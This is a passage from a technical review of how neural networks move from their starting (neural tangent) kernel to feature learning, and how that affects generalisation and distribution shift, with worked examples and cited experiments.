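A convolutional network with a fully connected last layer generalised poorly to a missing position, even though convolutional layers handle an image in the same way at every position. Averaging over all positions before the last layer gives the kernel the same values for every shifted copy of an image, and the error then fell to zero, as the formula predicts. For rotations, this architecture made small errors that the formula didn't predict well.

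Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry from data. Their experiments support this for small networks trained from scratch on digits with ordinary settings. They acknowledge that feature learning, other data sets or other starting weights might give a different result. In the equivalence task, the scale of the starting weights can determine whether a network generalises.

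### Pretrained models

A model already trained on a large body of text or images starts with a different kernel, which could remove these failures. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, tested this on language models with one to four billion parameters. They finetuned the models (trained them further) on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands would win. When the answers followed a consistent order, the models correctly ordered new pairs.

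They then added an exception. In an example with nine items, A to I, each item beats the next, but F also beats D, so D, E and F form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. A new pair such as (C, G) should still follow the general order, since neither item is in the loop.

The kernel theory predicts that this pair is fragile. On new pairs the kernel still subtracts ranks, but the loop lowers the ranks of A, B and C and raises those of G, H and I. For the two-layer ReLU kernel, the prediction is 0.73 for (A, C) but only 0.07 for (C, G). A ridge penalty of 0.2 reduces the first to 0.53 and the second to −0.02, which is wrong. The penalty makes the predictions worse because, like g, it adds to each training pair's similarity to itself, so it has the same effect on new pairs as more memorisation.

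The finetuned models made errors of this kind. Accuracy was generally above chance on new pairs from the same side of the loop, such as (A, C). On pairs from opposite sides it varied widely, and some models were systematically wrong. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the last layer, a stronger penalty eventually pushed accuracy below chance on (C, G) but never on (A, C). Adding items outside the loop reduced accuracy more than lengthening the loop did, again as the theory predicts.

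The last-layer result is the least surprising, because a model with fixed features is a kernel model. The effect of adding items is stronger evidence, since it also appeared when all the weights were trainable. So pretraining does not by itself remove the failures that the kernel predicts, at least at this scale. Much larger models may behave differently. The experiment tested order, which sums can represent, but not equivalence.

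Evidence on unusual poses is less direct. Perin and Deny cite a 2025 experiment in which people recognised objects in unusual poses better than leading image networks and most vision-language models did. The experiment shows that larger networks also have difficulty with unusual poses, but it didn't test whether a kernel predicts their errors.

Pretraining can also help a fixed kernel. Cheng and Lippl's models generalised better when the poker hands had their true order than when the order was reversed, so the models' features already contained relevant knowledge. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem assumes there is no such knowledge. If pretraining has already made A and C similar, even a kernel that stays fixed during finetuning may generalise to A = C.

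## How does training move a deep network away from its starting kernel?

Fixed-kernel theory assumes a very wide network, small training steps, and starting weights scaled so that small changes to them are enough to fit the labels. Ordinary training can break each of these assumptions.

### What keeps the kernel fixed

**Width.** Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, study two-layer ReLU networks whose predictions differ from the kernel's by an amount proportional to one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves the difference. According to Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, the kernel description applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, and nearly all networks in use are too narrow to meet this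 condition. For example, a network with 1,000 units per layer trained on 50,000 images does not meet it.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) reviews results showing that when a network is deep relative to its width, its kernel varies so much between random starts that the spread exceeds the average. No single formula therefore describes the kernel, even before training.

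**Scale.** *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies models in which multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^D, where D is the number of layers. ReLU networks without biases have this property. Multiplying the starting weights by α makes the gradients α^(D−1) times as large, so the weights need to move only 1/α^(D−1) as far to fit the same labels. They move 1/α^D as far relative to their new starting size. With three layers, doubling the starting weights cuts this relative movement to an eighth, and halving them makes it eight times as large.

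Woodworth and colleagues found that width and the scale of the starting weights together determine whether a wide two-layer linear model learns features. With k hidden units and random starting weights of variance v, the model stays in the kernel regime when v·k is much larger than 1 and learns features when v·k is much smaller than 1. With 10,000 hidden units, feature learning therefore requires starting weights well below 0.01 in size.

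**Small steps.** The kernel argument treats training as a smooth flow. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate what a single large step does in a very wide linear network at the rich end of the scale. If K is the table of similarities between training inputs at the start, layer ℓ has the table

K + c·ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)·K y yᵀ K

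after one step, where c grows with the square of the step size. The added term makes inputs more similar if they line up with the labels in the same way. It is 5 times as large in the second layer as in the first, and 14 times as large in the third.

However, a changed kernel doesn't always change the predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin show that the minimum-norm fit with the new kernel is identical to the fit with the old one. In the two-feature example, with the training point (1, 2), the step multiplies that point's similarity to itself and its similarity to (1, −2) by the same factor. This factor cancels in the kernel formula, so the prediction at (1, −2) stays at −0.6. With a ridge penalty, the new kernel does change the predictions, but only by multiplying them all by the same constant.

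### From the smallest squares to the smallest absolute values

Other architectures change the fit itself. Woodworth and colleagues analyse a diagonal linear network, in which every feature has its own weights. The coefficient of feature i is

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²,

and all the u's and v's start at the same value α. The network therefore starts at zero, and its output is linear in x. Only the way it stores the coefficients differs from an ordinary linear model.

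This difference matters because the gradient of uᵢ² is 2uᵢ, so each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size. In the two-feature example, where the second feature is always twice the first, the exponential growth rate of u₂ is twice that of u₁. If training multiplies u₁² by G, it multiplies u₂² by G². The v's shrink by the same factors, so the coefficients are

β₁ = α²(G − 1/G) and β₂ = α²(G² − 1/G²).

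Training stops when β₁ + 2β₂ = 1. If α is large, G only has to rise slightly above 1, and the two coefficients keep the ratio 1 to 2 that the kernel gives. If α is small, G has to become large, and β₂ becomes much larger than β₁.

| Starting size α | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Prediction at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.200 | 0.400 | −0.600 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 | −0.602 |
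| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 | −0.866 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 | −0.986 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The true answer is 1, so feature learning makes the prediction worse here. The tangent kernel moves in the same direction. It weights the two features equally at the start, but with α = 0.01 it weights the second about 70 times as heavily as the first by the end of training.

Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for any data the network can fit, training selects the exact fit with the smallest value of

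Σᵢ α² q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. For large z, q(z) is close to |z| log |z|. As α shrinks, the logarithm becomes almost the same for every coefficient, so the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

No kernel has this second norm, because a kernel's norm obeys the parallelogram rule, ‖a + b‖² + ‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖². For a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the sum of absolute values gives 8 on the left and 4 on the right. So no kernel chosen in advance can reproduce the rule by which the network selects its fit, although one may happen to agree with it on a particular data set.

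The solution can approach the limit very slowly as α shrinks. In the example, β₁ shrinks in proportion to α. If the second feature were only 1.1 times the first, reducing β₁ tenfold would require an α about 300,000 times smaller. For some problems the required α is exponentially small. A three-layer network reaches the same limit at a much larger α than a two-layer network, so a deeper network leaves the kernel regime more easily.

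### When learning features helps, and when the kernel misleads

The same preference can also lead to the right answer. Suppose the second feature is always half the first, and the label is still the first feature. The kernel's fit has weights (0.8, 0.4) and predicts 0.6 at (1, −0.5). Minimising the sum of absolute values gives weights (1, 0), which match the true rule and predict 1.

The two cases differ only in the units of the second feature. Both norms favour the larger feature, the kernel norm partly and the sparse norm completely. If every weight starts at the same size, feature learning strengthens the starting kernel's bias towards the larger feature, so the kernel at least predicts the sign of the answer.

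This no longer holds if the starting sizes differ. In the original example, if the weights of the first feature start three times as large as those of the second, the starting kernel weights the first feature nine times as heavily as the second. Its fit is then (9/13, 2/13), which predicts 0.38 at (1, −2). Woodworth and colleagues prove, however, that the relative starting sizes have no effect in the limit of small starting weights. As the overall scale shrinks, the network's prediction still approaches −1, so the kernel's prediction has the wrong sign.

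The preference for sparse solutions comes from the diagonal architecture. In a fully connected linear network, training changes each hidden unit's input weights only in directions spanned by the training inputs. Suppose such a network starts from tiny weights and trains on points where the second feature is twice the first. Its coefficients then stay in the ratio 1 to 2, and it predicts −0.6 however much its kernel changes.

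When a rule depends on few features, the sparse fit can need far fewer examples than the kernel's fit. If r out of d features matter, the sparse fit needs on the order of r·log d examples, while the kernel's fit needs on the order of d. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is roughly 90 examples for the sparse fit and 10,000 for the kernel's, ignoring constants.

Woodworth and colleagues also tested the wide two-layer linear model on unseen combinations. They trained it on 60 entries of a 10 × 10 table in which every row was a multiple of the same row, then tested it on the other 40. When v·k was well below 1, the model recovered the missing entries. When v·k was well above 1, it fitted the 60 entries but left the others at their random starting values, as its kernel predicts. In a wide model, the random weights for different columns are nearly at right angles, so two entries in the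 same row have almost no similarity under the kernel, and training on one has almost no effect on the other.

### Three points and a straight line

If a two-layer ReLU network is trained on the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), its predicted output at x = 4 depends heavily on the details of the network's initialisation.

In the usual account of the kernel regime, the network fits a natural cubic spline, which is the curve through the points with the smallest integral of the squared second derivative. The spline continues as a straight line beyond the data. For these three points, its slope at x = 2 is −1.5, so it predicts −3 at x = 4. In the usual account of feature learning, the network joins the points with straight lines. The last line has a slope of −1, so the prediction at x = 4 is −2.

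*Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) shows that for each hidden unit, the squared output weight minus the squares of the first-layer weight and bias stays constant during training. If the first-layer weights start much larger than the output weights, almost all the change has to occur in the output weights, so each unit's breakpoint, the input at which it switches on or off, hardly moves. If the biases also start with a uniform distribution, the fit is a cubic spline. A Gaussian distribution gives a different curve.

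Jin and Montúfar prove a similar result for networks that train both layers with a common step size. Their output weights start at about one over the square root of the width, which keeps the first-layer gradients small, so training again changes the function almost entirely through the output weights. They require the initial breakpoints to cover the data evenly. The default initialisation in the software library PyTorch draws weights and biases from the same uniform range, which spreads the breakpoints evenly only between −1 and 1. The result also describes the change from the network's initial function, and it is exact only after subtracting a suitable straight line from the labels. Without this subtraction, and with breakpoints spread evenly from −4 to 4, the kernel formula gives −2.76 instead of −3.

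Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) prove in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* that joining the points with straight lines minimises the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, over two-layer ReLU networks of any width. In general, other functions can achieve the same minimum, but for these three points the straight-line fit is the only one that does. A slight penalty on the size of the weights would therefore select this fit, but the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent from small weights finds it.

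The evidence for that step is mostly experimental. Woodworth and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units and found that the fit approached straight lines as the starting weights shrank. Williams and colleagues explain why by showing that the breakpoints move and gather at the data points when the output weights start much larger than the first-layer ones. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) reports the same gathering at intermediate starting scales.

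The kernel formula also gives predictions for Gaussian starts:

| What training does | Prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|
| Changes only the output weights, evenly spread breakpoints | −3 |
| Changes only the output weights, Gaussian start | −2.24 |
| Changes both layers in the kernel regime, Gaussian start | −0.63 |
| Finds the smallest weights (feature learning) | −2 |

The third row uses the ReLU kernel with biases, taken from the earlier comparison of five kernels. Training the first layer adds a kernel term that penalises steep slopes as well as curvature, so the prediction falls much more slowly. The kernels' predictions differ from one another by more than the feature-learning prediction differs from the cubic spline. Predicting how a network extrapolates therefore requires knowing each layer's starting distribution and which layers learn, as well as whether the network is in the kernel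 regime.

All four fits are straight or very nearly straight beyond x = 2, so Xu and colleagues' straightness test couldn't have distinguished them.

### How far do real networks move?

Woodworth and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 5,000 hidden units on handwritten digits, varying the scale of the starting weights. All the networks fitted the training labels perfectly. Test error was about 1.4% when the starting weights were up to twice the standard size and about 2.4% when they were at least 50 times that size. Training only the output layer gave 2.7%. In their experiments, the standard size was just outside the kernel regime. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly.

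Two studies partly disagree about how the kernel changes during training. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) found that the empirical NTK changes rapidly at the beginning of training and much less afterwards. Vyas and colleagues found settings in which the kernel kept improving at a steady rate through most of training. They measured improvement by how well the kernel could fit the task at each stage, which can keep rising while other measures of change slow down. On either account, the starting kernel no longer describes the network accurately from early in training.

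Vyas and colleagues also compared how fast networks and kernels improve with more data. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and fitted the test error with a power law, n^(−β), where n is the number of training images and a larger β means faster learning. They used the NTK scaling and the same optimiser throughout, so that the network and both kernels would agree at infinite width.

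| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| NTK at infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at the start | 0.185 | 42 times |

Comparing exponents is more informative than comparing accuracies at a single sample size, where a kernel can do better or worse than the network depending on the settings. The gap remained when the network was four times narrower or 16 times wider, and when it was trained without momentum or with early stopping. Unlike with a fixed kernel, the exponent changed with the learning rate, from 0.262 at a tenth of the original rate to 0.333 at three times the original rate.

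With a fixed training set of 4,000 images, test error first fell as the network became wider, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer with 1,000 images of house numbers and widths of up to 4,096. The infinite-width theory is therefore correct about very wide networks, but on these tasks the model it describes has higher test error than the one people would use. All these errors are on the source distribution, so the experiments don't show how far the network and its kernel differ on unfamiliar inputs.

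In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small image data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 to find the width at which feature learning fades. That width was less than a tenth of the typical width of a large language model. This is weak evidence that language models are close to the kernel regime, because the training set was kept small while the width increased. If feature learning fades only once the width exceeds the number of examples, a small training set makes it fade at a smaller width. Language models have vastly more training examples than units per layer, and they may use a different scaling.

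### A defence of the large-width theory

St-Arnaud and colleagues think that researchers have dismissed the wide-network kernel (NTK) too quickly. They first question whether training a very wide network is really "lazy". Each hidden unit's value barely changes, but they found experimentally that the total change across a layer doesn't vanish, and they prove that the last hidden layer doesn't stay constant. They conclude that the division between lazy training and feature learning is too simple, and that the NTK remains a good baseline for networks too wide to train.

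A network's units can change substantially in total while its kernel stays almost fixed. Suppose each of 10,000 units changes by 0.01. The combined change has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. But the similarity of two inputs is an average over units, so if the units' values are around 1, it changes by at most about 2%. With 100 times as many units, each changing by 0.001, the combined change is still 1 and the similarity changes by at most about 0.2%. The combined change is enough to fit the labels, but the rule for spreading labels to new inputs, which is what matters for extrapolation, stays almost the same.

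As an infinitely wide ReLU network gets deeper, its kernel distinguishes less and less between inputs outside the training set, and in the limit the prediction no longer depends on the input. St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the prediction stays well behaved and still depends on the input if the depth and the stopping time grow at suitable rates as the training set grows. This answers an objection to the theory of deep kernels, but it doesn't explain the faster learning that Vyas and colleagues measured in networks of ordinary width.

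### What networks can learn and fixed kernels cannot

When a kernel depends on the inner product of high-dimensional inputs, the amount of data limits how complex a rule it can learn. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues show that learning a polynomial of degree ℓ in d input dimensions takes about d^ℓ examples. The linear and quadratic limits described earlier are the cases ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 2. If the label is the product of 3 out of 1,000 independent inputs, for instance, the kernel needs on the order of a billion examples. A network that learned which three inputs matter would then only have to learn a function of those three inputs.

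A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so d² is about 9.4 million, far more than the 50,000 training images. But the limit assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions, and photographs vary much more in some than in others. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues name feature learning as one way past the limit. The other is built-in structure, such as connecting each unit to a small patch of the image and using the same weights for every patch. A fixed kernel can also have such structure, so breaking the polynomial limit doesn't prove that a network has learned features.

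Many theorems show that trained networks can learn particular rules much faster than any method with fixed features. Until recently, all of them assumed a specific distribution of inputs, such as a Gaussian. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that fixed features can't always match a trained network even when the network has to succeed on every distribution.

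The rules in this proof take as input m blocks of m² bits. Each block has one condition, which requires certain bits to have certain values, and the answer is yes if at least one block meets its condition. Any fixed set of features that can represent all such rules with a linear classifier must contain at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c. A two-layer ReLU network can learn the rules in time whose exponent grows as m^(2/3), up to logarithms. For m = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent is 100 for the network's learning time and 1,000 for the number of fixed features.

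Training has two stages. The first takes a single large gradient step on the hidden layer, adding random noise to the biases when computing the gradient. Before this step, the hidden units respond almost at random. Afterwards, a few of them count the bits in their block that have values relevant to the condition. The second stage trains only the output weights on these new features, as in a kernel method. A single step on the hidden layer is therefore enough for the separation.

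Barzilai's network has an advantage because its hidden units are already divided into the correct blocks. Its width and training time are far smaller than 2^(cm) but still grow faster than any power of m. The guarantee holds for every distribution of inputs, provided the training and test inputs come from the same one.

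## Does learning features help or hurt under distribution shift?

Most of the measured advantages of feature learning are for test inputs from the training distribution. Experiments have found that under a shift, a network's final kernel can suit the target better or worse than its initial one.

### New symbols in a same-or-different task

The clearest benefit of feature learning comes from a task in which a network judges whether two symbols are the same. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) represented each symbol as a random d-dimensional vector of length about 1. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on pairs from a fixed set of L symbols and tested them on pairs of new symbols. Changing one parameter, which scales the output and the learning rate, moved the networks from the kernel regime to feature learning.

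Networks that learned features needed very few symbols. Tong and Pehlevan derived an approximate formula for their accuracy on new symbols,

1/2 + (1/2)·Φ(√(2(L² − L)/(13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 91% for 3 symbols and 97.5% for 5, whatever the value of d. The simulations agreed closely with the formula.

In the kernel regime, the error is provably at most of order exp(−L/d²), where L is the number of symbols and d is their dimension. L may therefore have to grow as d², which is 4,096 for d = 64, ignoring constants. In simulations, networks in this regime needed many more symbols than the others, and the number they needed increased with d. The dimension doesn't affect whether two symbols are the same, so these networks are sensitive to an irrelevant detail.

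According to Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem, a fixed kernel can't learn equality if all pairs of different items are equally similar. Random vectors don't quite meet that assumption, because different vectors overlap by small, varying amounts. The inner product z1·z2 of the two vectors in a pair is close to 1 if they match and close to 0 otherwise, so it solves the task. But it is a quadratic function of the input, and a kernel typically needs about d² examples to learn one.

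### Why the learned solution transfers

Four hidden units are enough to solve the task for almost any symbols. Let s be a fixed vector and ρ a large number, and let the output be

|s·(z1 + z2)| − ρ·|s·(z1 − z2)|.

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units. When the symbols match, the second term is exactly zero and the output is positive. When they differ, the two absolute values have the same distribution, so a large ρ usually makes the output negative, which is the correct answer. This happens with probability (2/π)·arctan ρ, which is 94% for ρ = 10.

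Training produces this structure because it separates matching pairs from differing ones. Suppose a hidden unit squares its input, with weights v1 on the first symbol and v2 on the second. Its average response is higher for matching pairs than for differing pairs by 2(v1·v2)/d. A unit that counts towards "same" therefore separates the pairs best when v1 and v2 are equal, and one that counts towards "different" when they are opposite. Tong and Pehlevan proved this for squared units with fixed output weights and unlimited symbols. The ReLU networks that learned features developed the same pattern. It can't form in the kernel regime, because the hidden weights barely leave their random starting values.

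The cancellation doesn't depend on which symbols appeared in training, so the solution extends to new ones. When Tong and Pehlevan added random noise to every symbol, feature-learning networks with enough training symbols still matched the best possible accuracy on new symbols. Networks closer to the kernel regime generally levelled off at a lower accuracy.

Learning more features also mostly helped on image tasks. Tong and Pehlevan trained fully connected networks to judge whether two random bit patterns in an image were the same, and whether two shapes made of five squares were the same, counting rotated copies as the same shape. In both tasks, networks that learned more features needed fewer training patterns or shapes to succeed on new ones, and enlarging the blank background harmed them less. In a third task, networks received features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and judged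 whether two CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to the same class. They were tested on new classes. More feature learning generally helped here too, but the network with the strongest feature learning did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it overfitted the limited set of classes.

### Late generalisation as a change of regime

In grokking, a network's training error falls early but its held-out error falls much later. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that this happens because the network first fits the labels approximately as its initial kernel would, and its features change only later.

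They worked this out for a two-layer network whose hidden units compute h + εh²/2 from a weighted sum h. The true rule is (β·x)²/2, where β is a fixed direction among D input dimensions. For ε = 1, the starting kernel is

x·x' + (x·x')².

With Gaussian inputs in D = 100 dimensions, this kernel's eigenvalue for linear functions is 50 times its eigenvalue for quadratic ones. Early in training, the network therefore fits a quadratic rule partly with linear functions, and its test error rises. Later, the hidden weights turn towards β and the test error falls. The starting kernel would need on the order of D² examples to learn the rule, while a network that finds β needs on the order of D examples. Delayed generalisation is possible when the number of training examples is between these two amounts.

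The main evidence is that the researchers could control the delay. They lengthened it by multiplying the network's output by a larger number, which keeps training in the kernel regime for longer, and removed it by using a small enough multiplier. The same control worked on handwritten digits and on a one-layer Transformer that learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division). In two-layer networks, grokking also occurred without any penalty on the weights and while the weights were growing, which rules out shrinking weights as a general explanation.

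*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the later stage as a slow drift through solutions that fit the training data exactly, from the kernel-regime solution to one typical of feature learning. A forecast from the starting kernel can therefore be right when the network first fits its data but wrong by the end of training, even though the network's predictions on the training data have hardly changed. These experiments show that learned features can improve predictions on unseen inputs, but they did not test shifted inputs, because the held-out data came from the training distribution.

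The case for a change of regime is weaker for Transformers. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, re-examined modular addition with a one-layer Transformer and found a problem with the output multiplier α as a control. The earlier work divided the learning rate by α², which keeps the early training speed constant for squared error and plain gradient descent. But AdamW, the usual optimiser for this task, already rescales each step by the typical size of the gradient. With α = 10, dividing by α² makes the steps about 100 times smaller and, in standard software, weakens weight decay by the same factor.

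When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and larger multipliers shortened the delay. They also found that the Transformer's features changed substantially throughout training, with no separate stage in which they stayed fixed. The delay also depended on where layer normalisation was placed, and was shortest when it came only before the fully connected part of the Transformer. These results make it doubtful that this Transformer begins in the kernel regime, so even its early predictions may not be those of its starting kernel, though they don't suggest that a fixed kernel could solve the task.

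### Features the label doesn't need

Feature learning can also pick up parts of the input that carry no information about the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks. The inputs combine core features, whose sign gives the label, with background features that are independent of it. The background features lie between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 on the target, while the distribution of the core features stays the same.

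The background here is useless for prediction even on the source distribution, unlike the spurious features that larger models can exploit. A classifier that used only the core features would be perfect on both distributions. The network learns the background anyway, because its hidden units come to respond to only one class.

Each unit starts with a slight random preference for one class. Training strengthens the preference until the unit is active for nearly all examples of that class and almost none of the other. A ReLU unit's weights change only in response to examples that activate it. The change in its weight on a background feature is therefore proportional to

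(average background value over active examples of the preferred class) − (the same for the other class),

with each average counting inactive examples as zero. If the background value averages 0.5 in both classes, this is close to 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the weight on the background grows. A linear unit is always active, so for it the difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks trained in the same way learn almost none of the background.

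On the source distribution, the network's loss goes to zero despite the contamination. On the target distribution, the background turns negative and reduces the input to every unit that had learned it. Some units switch off, and the core features they carried disappear from the output. Zhang and colleagues prove that the target loss then stays high. A penalty on weight size doesn't prevent this.

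The theorem compares a ReLU network with a linear one, so it doesn't show that a ReLU network in the kernel regime would avoid the problem. An example with one core feature and one background feature suggests it wouldn't. Suppose the label equals the core feature and the training inputs, written as (core, background), are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). In the target distribution the background is −1, and the correct label at (1, −1) is 1.

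| Fit to the two training points | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, smallest weights | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed kernel of a two-layer ReLU network without biases | 1 | 0.19 |
| Two-layer ReLU network without biases, smallest weights | 1 | 0 |

The fixed kernel gives 0.19 because (1, −1) is at right angles to one training input and opposite the other, so it is not very similar to either. The ReLU network with the smallest weights, the kind of fit that feature learning tends to favour, has one unit pointing along each training input, and neither unit responds to (1, −1). In this example, most of the harm comes from the ReLU, and feature learning adds a little more.

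Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect in deep networks. They took CLIP, an image model that is robust to many shifts, and trained new networks with the same architecture to reproduce its internal representations. They fitted a linear classifier to each set of representations. The copies did about as well as CLIP on the source data. On shifted versions of ImageNet, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. They did even worse on wildlife photographs from new locations and on DomainNet, which contains the same objects in different artistic styles.

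Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this gap, since any spurious correlations in CLIP's representations should affect CLIP and its copies alike. But the copies learned CLIP's outputs only on source images, and many functions that match those outputs differ on other images. Some gap on other images would therefore be likely even without contamination.

After training, the units in these deep networks responded strongly to a few classes and hardly at all to most, as the theory requires, but they were less selective on shifted images. When the researchers added red borders to CIFAR-10 images, unrelated to the label, visualisations of a network's learned features showed clear changes in colour. These findings make contamination plausible in deep networks, but they don't measure how much of the lost accuracy it causes.

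### When training damages good features

The network in the Zhang experiments starts from random features. If a model starts with good features, further feature learning can make them worse. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues found that fine-tuning every layer of a pretrained network gave lower average accuracy on shifted data than training only the last layer. Training only the last layer keeps the kernel fixed, so in this comparison the fixed kernel did better.

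Training only the last layer was better on eight of the ten shifted data sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which had the mildest shifts.

| Shift | All layers trained | Only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, a similar set of photographs | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| Sketches to other styles (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% |

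The explanation is the same as in the earlier linear example. The last layer and the features adjust to each other on source inputs, but the features of inputs outside the training span don't change, so the new last layer no longer suits them. For two-layer linear networks with perfect pretrained features, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this target error is present throughout training, so early stopping can't remove it.

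They tested that prediction by using the shifted data to choose the best stopping time and learning rate. Training all layers still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the last layer alone. They also measured how far each image's features moved on a set of animal photographs in which the target contained new subtypes of the same animals. Source features moved further than target features, as predicted, but only by about 13%. The difference is much larger in the linear theory, where features outside the span don't move at all. Real source and target photographs evidently share many directions.

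The damage occurs because the last layer starts at random and must change a lot during training. In the earlier example of the network a·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), training only the output weight a recovered the true rule. Making all three parameters trainable after that changes nothing, because the training error is already zero.

The same two-step procedure worked in deep networks. Training the last layer first and then all layers gave an average accuracy of 85.7% on the source and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either step alone. On the animal photographs, the features changed roughly 20 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Good starting features were essential, however. With an older and weaker pretraining method, training all layers could do better on the target than training only the last.

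### How much feature learning is best?

These comparisons mostly compare strong feature learning with none, but its strength can vary continuously. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) varied it by changing the output multiplier, with smaller multipliers giving stronger feature learning. They trained several standard image networks to at least 99% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate strength. In one network on CIFAR-100, reducing the multiplier from its default of 1 to 1/16 raised the best test accuracy from 53.57% to 59.76%, and reducing it further lowered accuracy.

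Yeom and colleagues explain this for two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights. Each active hidden unit first turns towards the average training input of one class. With a limited, noisy sample, this average differs from the true class direction. Very strong feature learning brings the units so close to the sample average that they inherit its error, which they call over-alignment. Weaker feature learning allows a wider range of directions and leaves more room for overfitting. As the amount of data grows relative to the dimension, the sample average becomes more accurate and the best strength of feature learning increases.

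All these experiments used training and test images from the same distribution, so they don't show which strength is best under shift. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that training between the two regimes can generalise best, depending on the task.

In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with feature learning that ranged from very weak (nearly lazy) to very strong. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10C rose with the strength of feature learning. They also froze each network's features and fitted a new linear classifier to the classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these new classes rose at first too, but dropped sharply when feature learning became very strong.

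Accuracy rose on ordinary CIFAR-10 images as well as on corrupted ones. Since higher source accuracy goes with higher target accuracy across many models and shifts, the networks may have handled corruption better only because they were better classifiers. The result still counts against the idea that feature learning generally sacrifices robustness for source accuracy.

The drop on new classes is more informative because accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall with it. In the networks with very strong feature learning, the representations of each new class were more spread out relative to their centre or varied in more directions, depending on the architecture, which made the classes harder to separate with a linear rule. However, the test measures whether features are useful for a new task after further training, not how the original classifier extrapolates.

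### The condition for a benefit

Together, the results suggest that learning features helps on the target if the source labels lead the network to strengthen the input features that the target labels depend on, and if the rest of the input varies enough in training for its effects to cancel.

The same-or-different task meets this condition. Every symbol can appear in both matching and differing pairs, so a symbol's identity doesn't predict the answer, which depends on whether the two symbols match. Feature contamination occurs because the second part of the condition fails. The background is independent of the label, but its average is positive in both classes. If it averaged zero in each class, the units' unequal responses would no longer push its weight consistently in one direction, and most of the contamination should disappear.

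Chou and colleagues' two tests also fit the condition. Classifying a corrupted picture of a dog still depends on the features that separate dogs from the other nine classes. Recognising a new class may depend on distinctions that the network did not need for the original ten, and very strong feature learning can discard them.

Feature learning can do more harm when the starting features are already good. The kernel of a random network needed a great many symbols to recognise equality, so almost any relevant feature improved on it. The pretrained networks already had features that worked on the target, and training on source data that covered only some directions could spoil them. Feature learning can also strengthen a preference that is wrong from the start. In the diagonal network, the shift from squared to absolute weights made a wrong prediction worse.

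Source accuracy alone can't show whether the condition holds, because in both the contamination theorem and the linear fine-tuning example, the network predicts almost perfectly on the source and still fails on the target. Checking it requires some knowledge of how the target differs from the source, or at least a few labelled examples from the target.

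## Can a kernel measured during or after training do better?

Training usually changes a deep network's kernel, so the kernel at the start only partly describes the finished network. An alternative is to measure the kernel throughout training. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) shows how to write a trained model's output in terms of these measurements. The result holds for differentiable models of any architecture and width, provided the training steps are very small.

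### Domingos's identity

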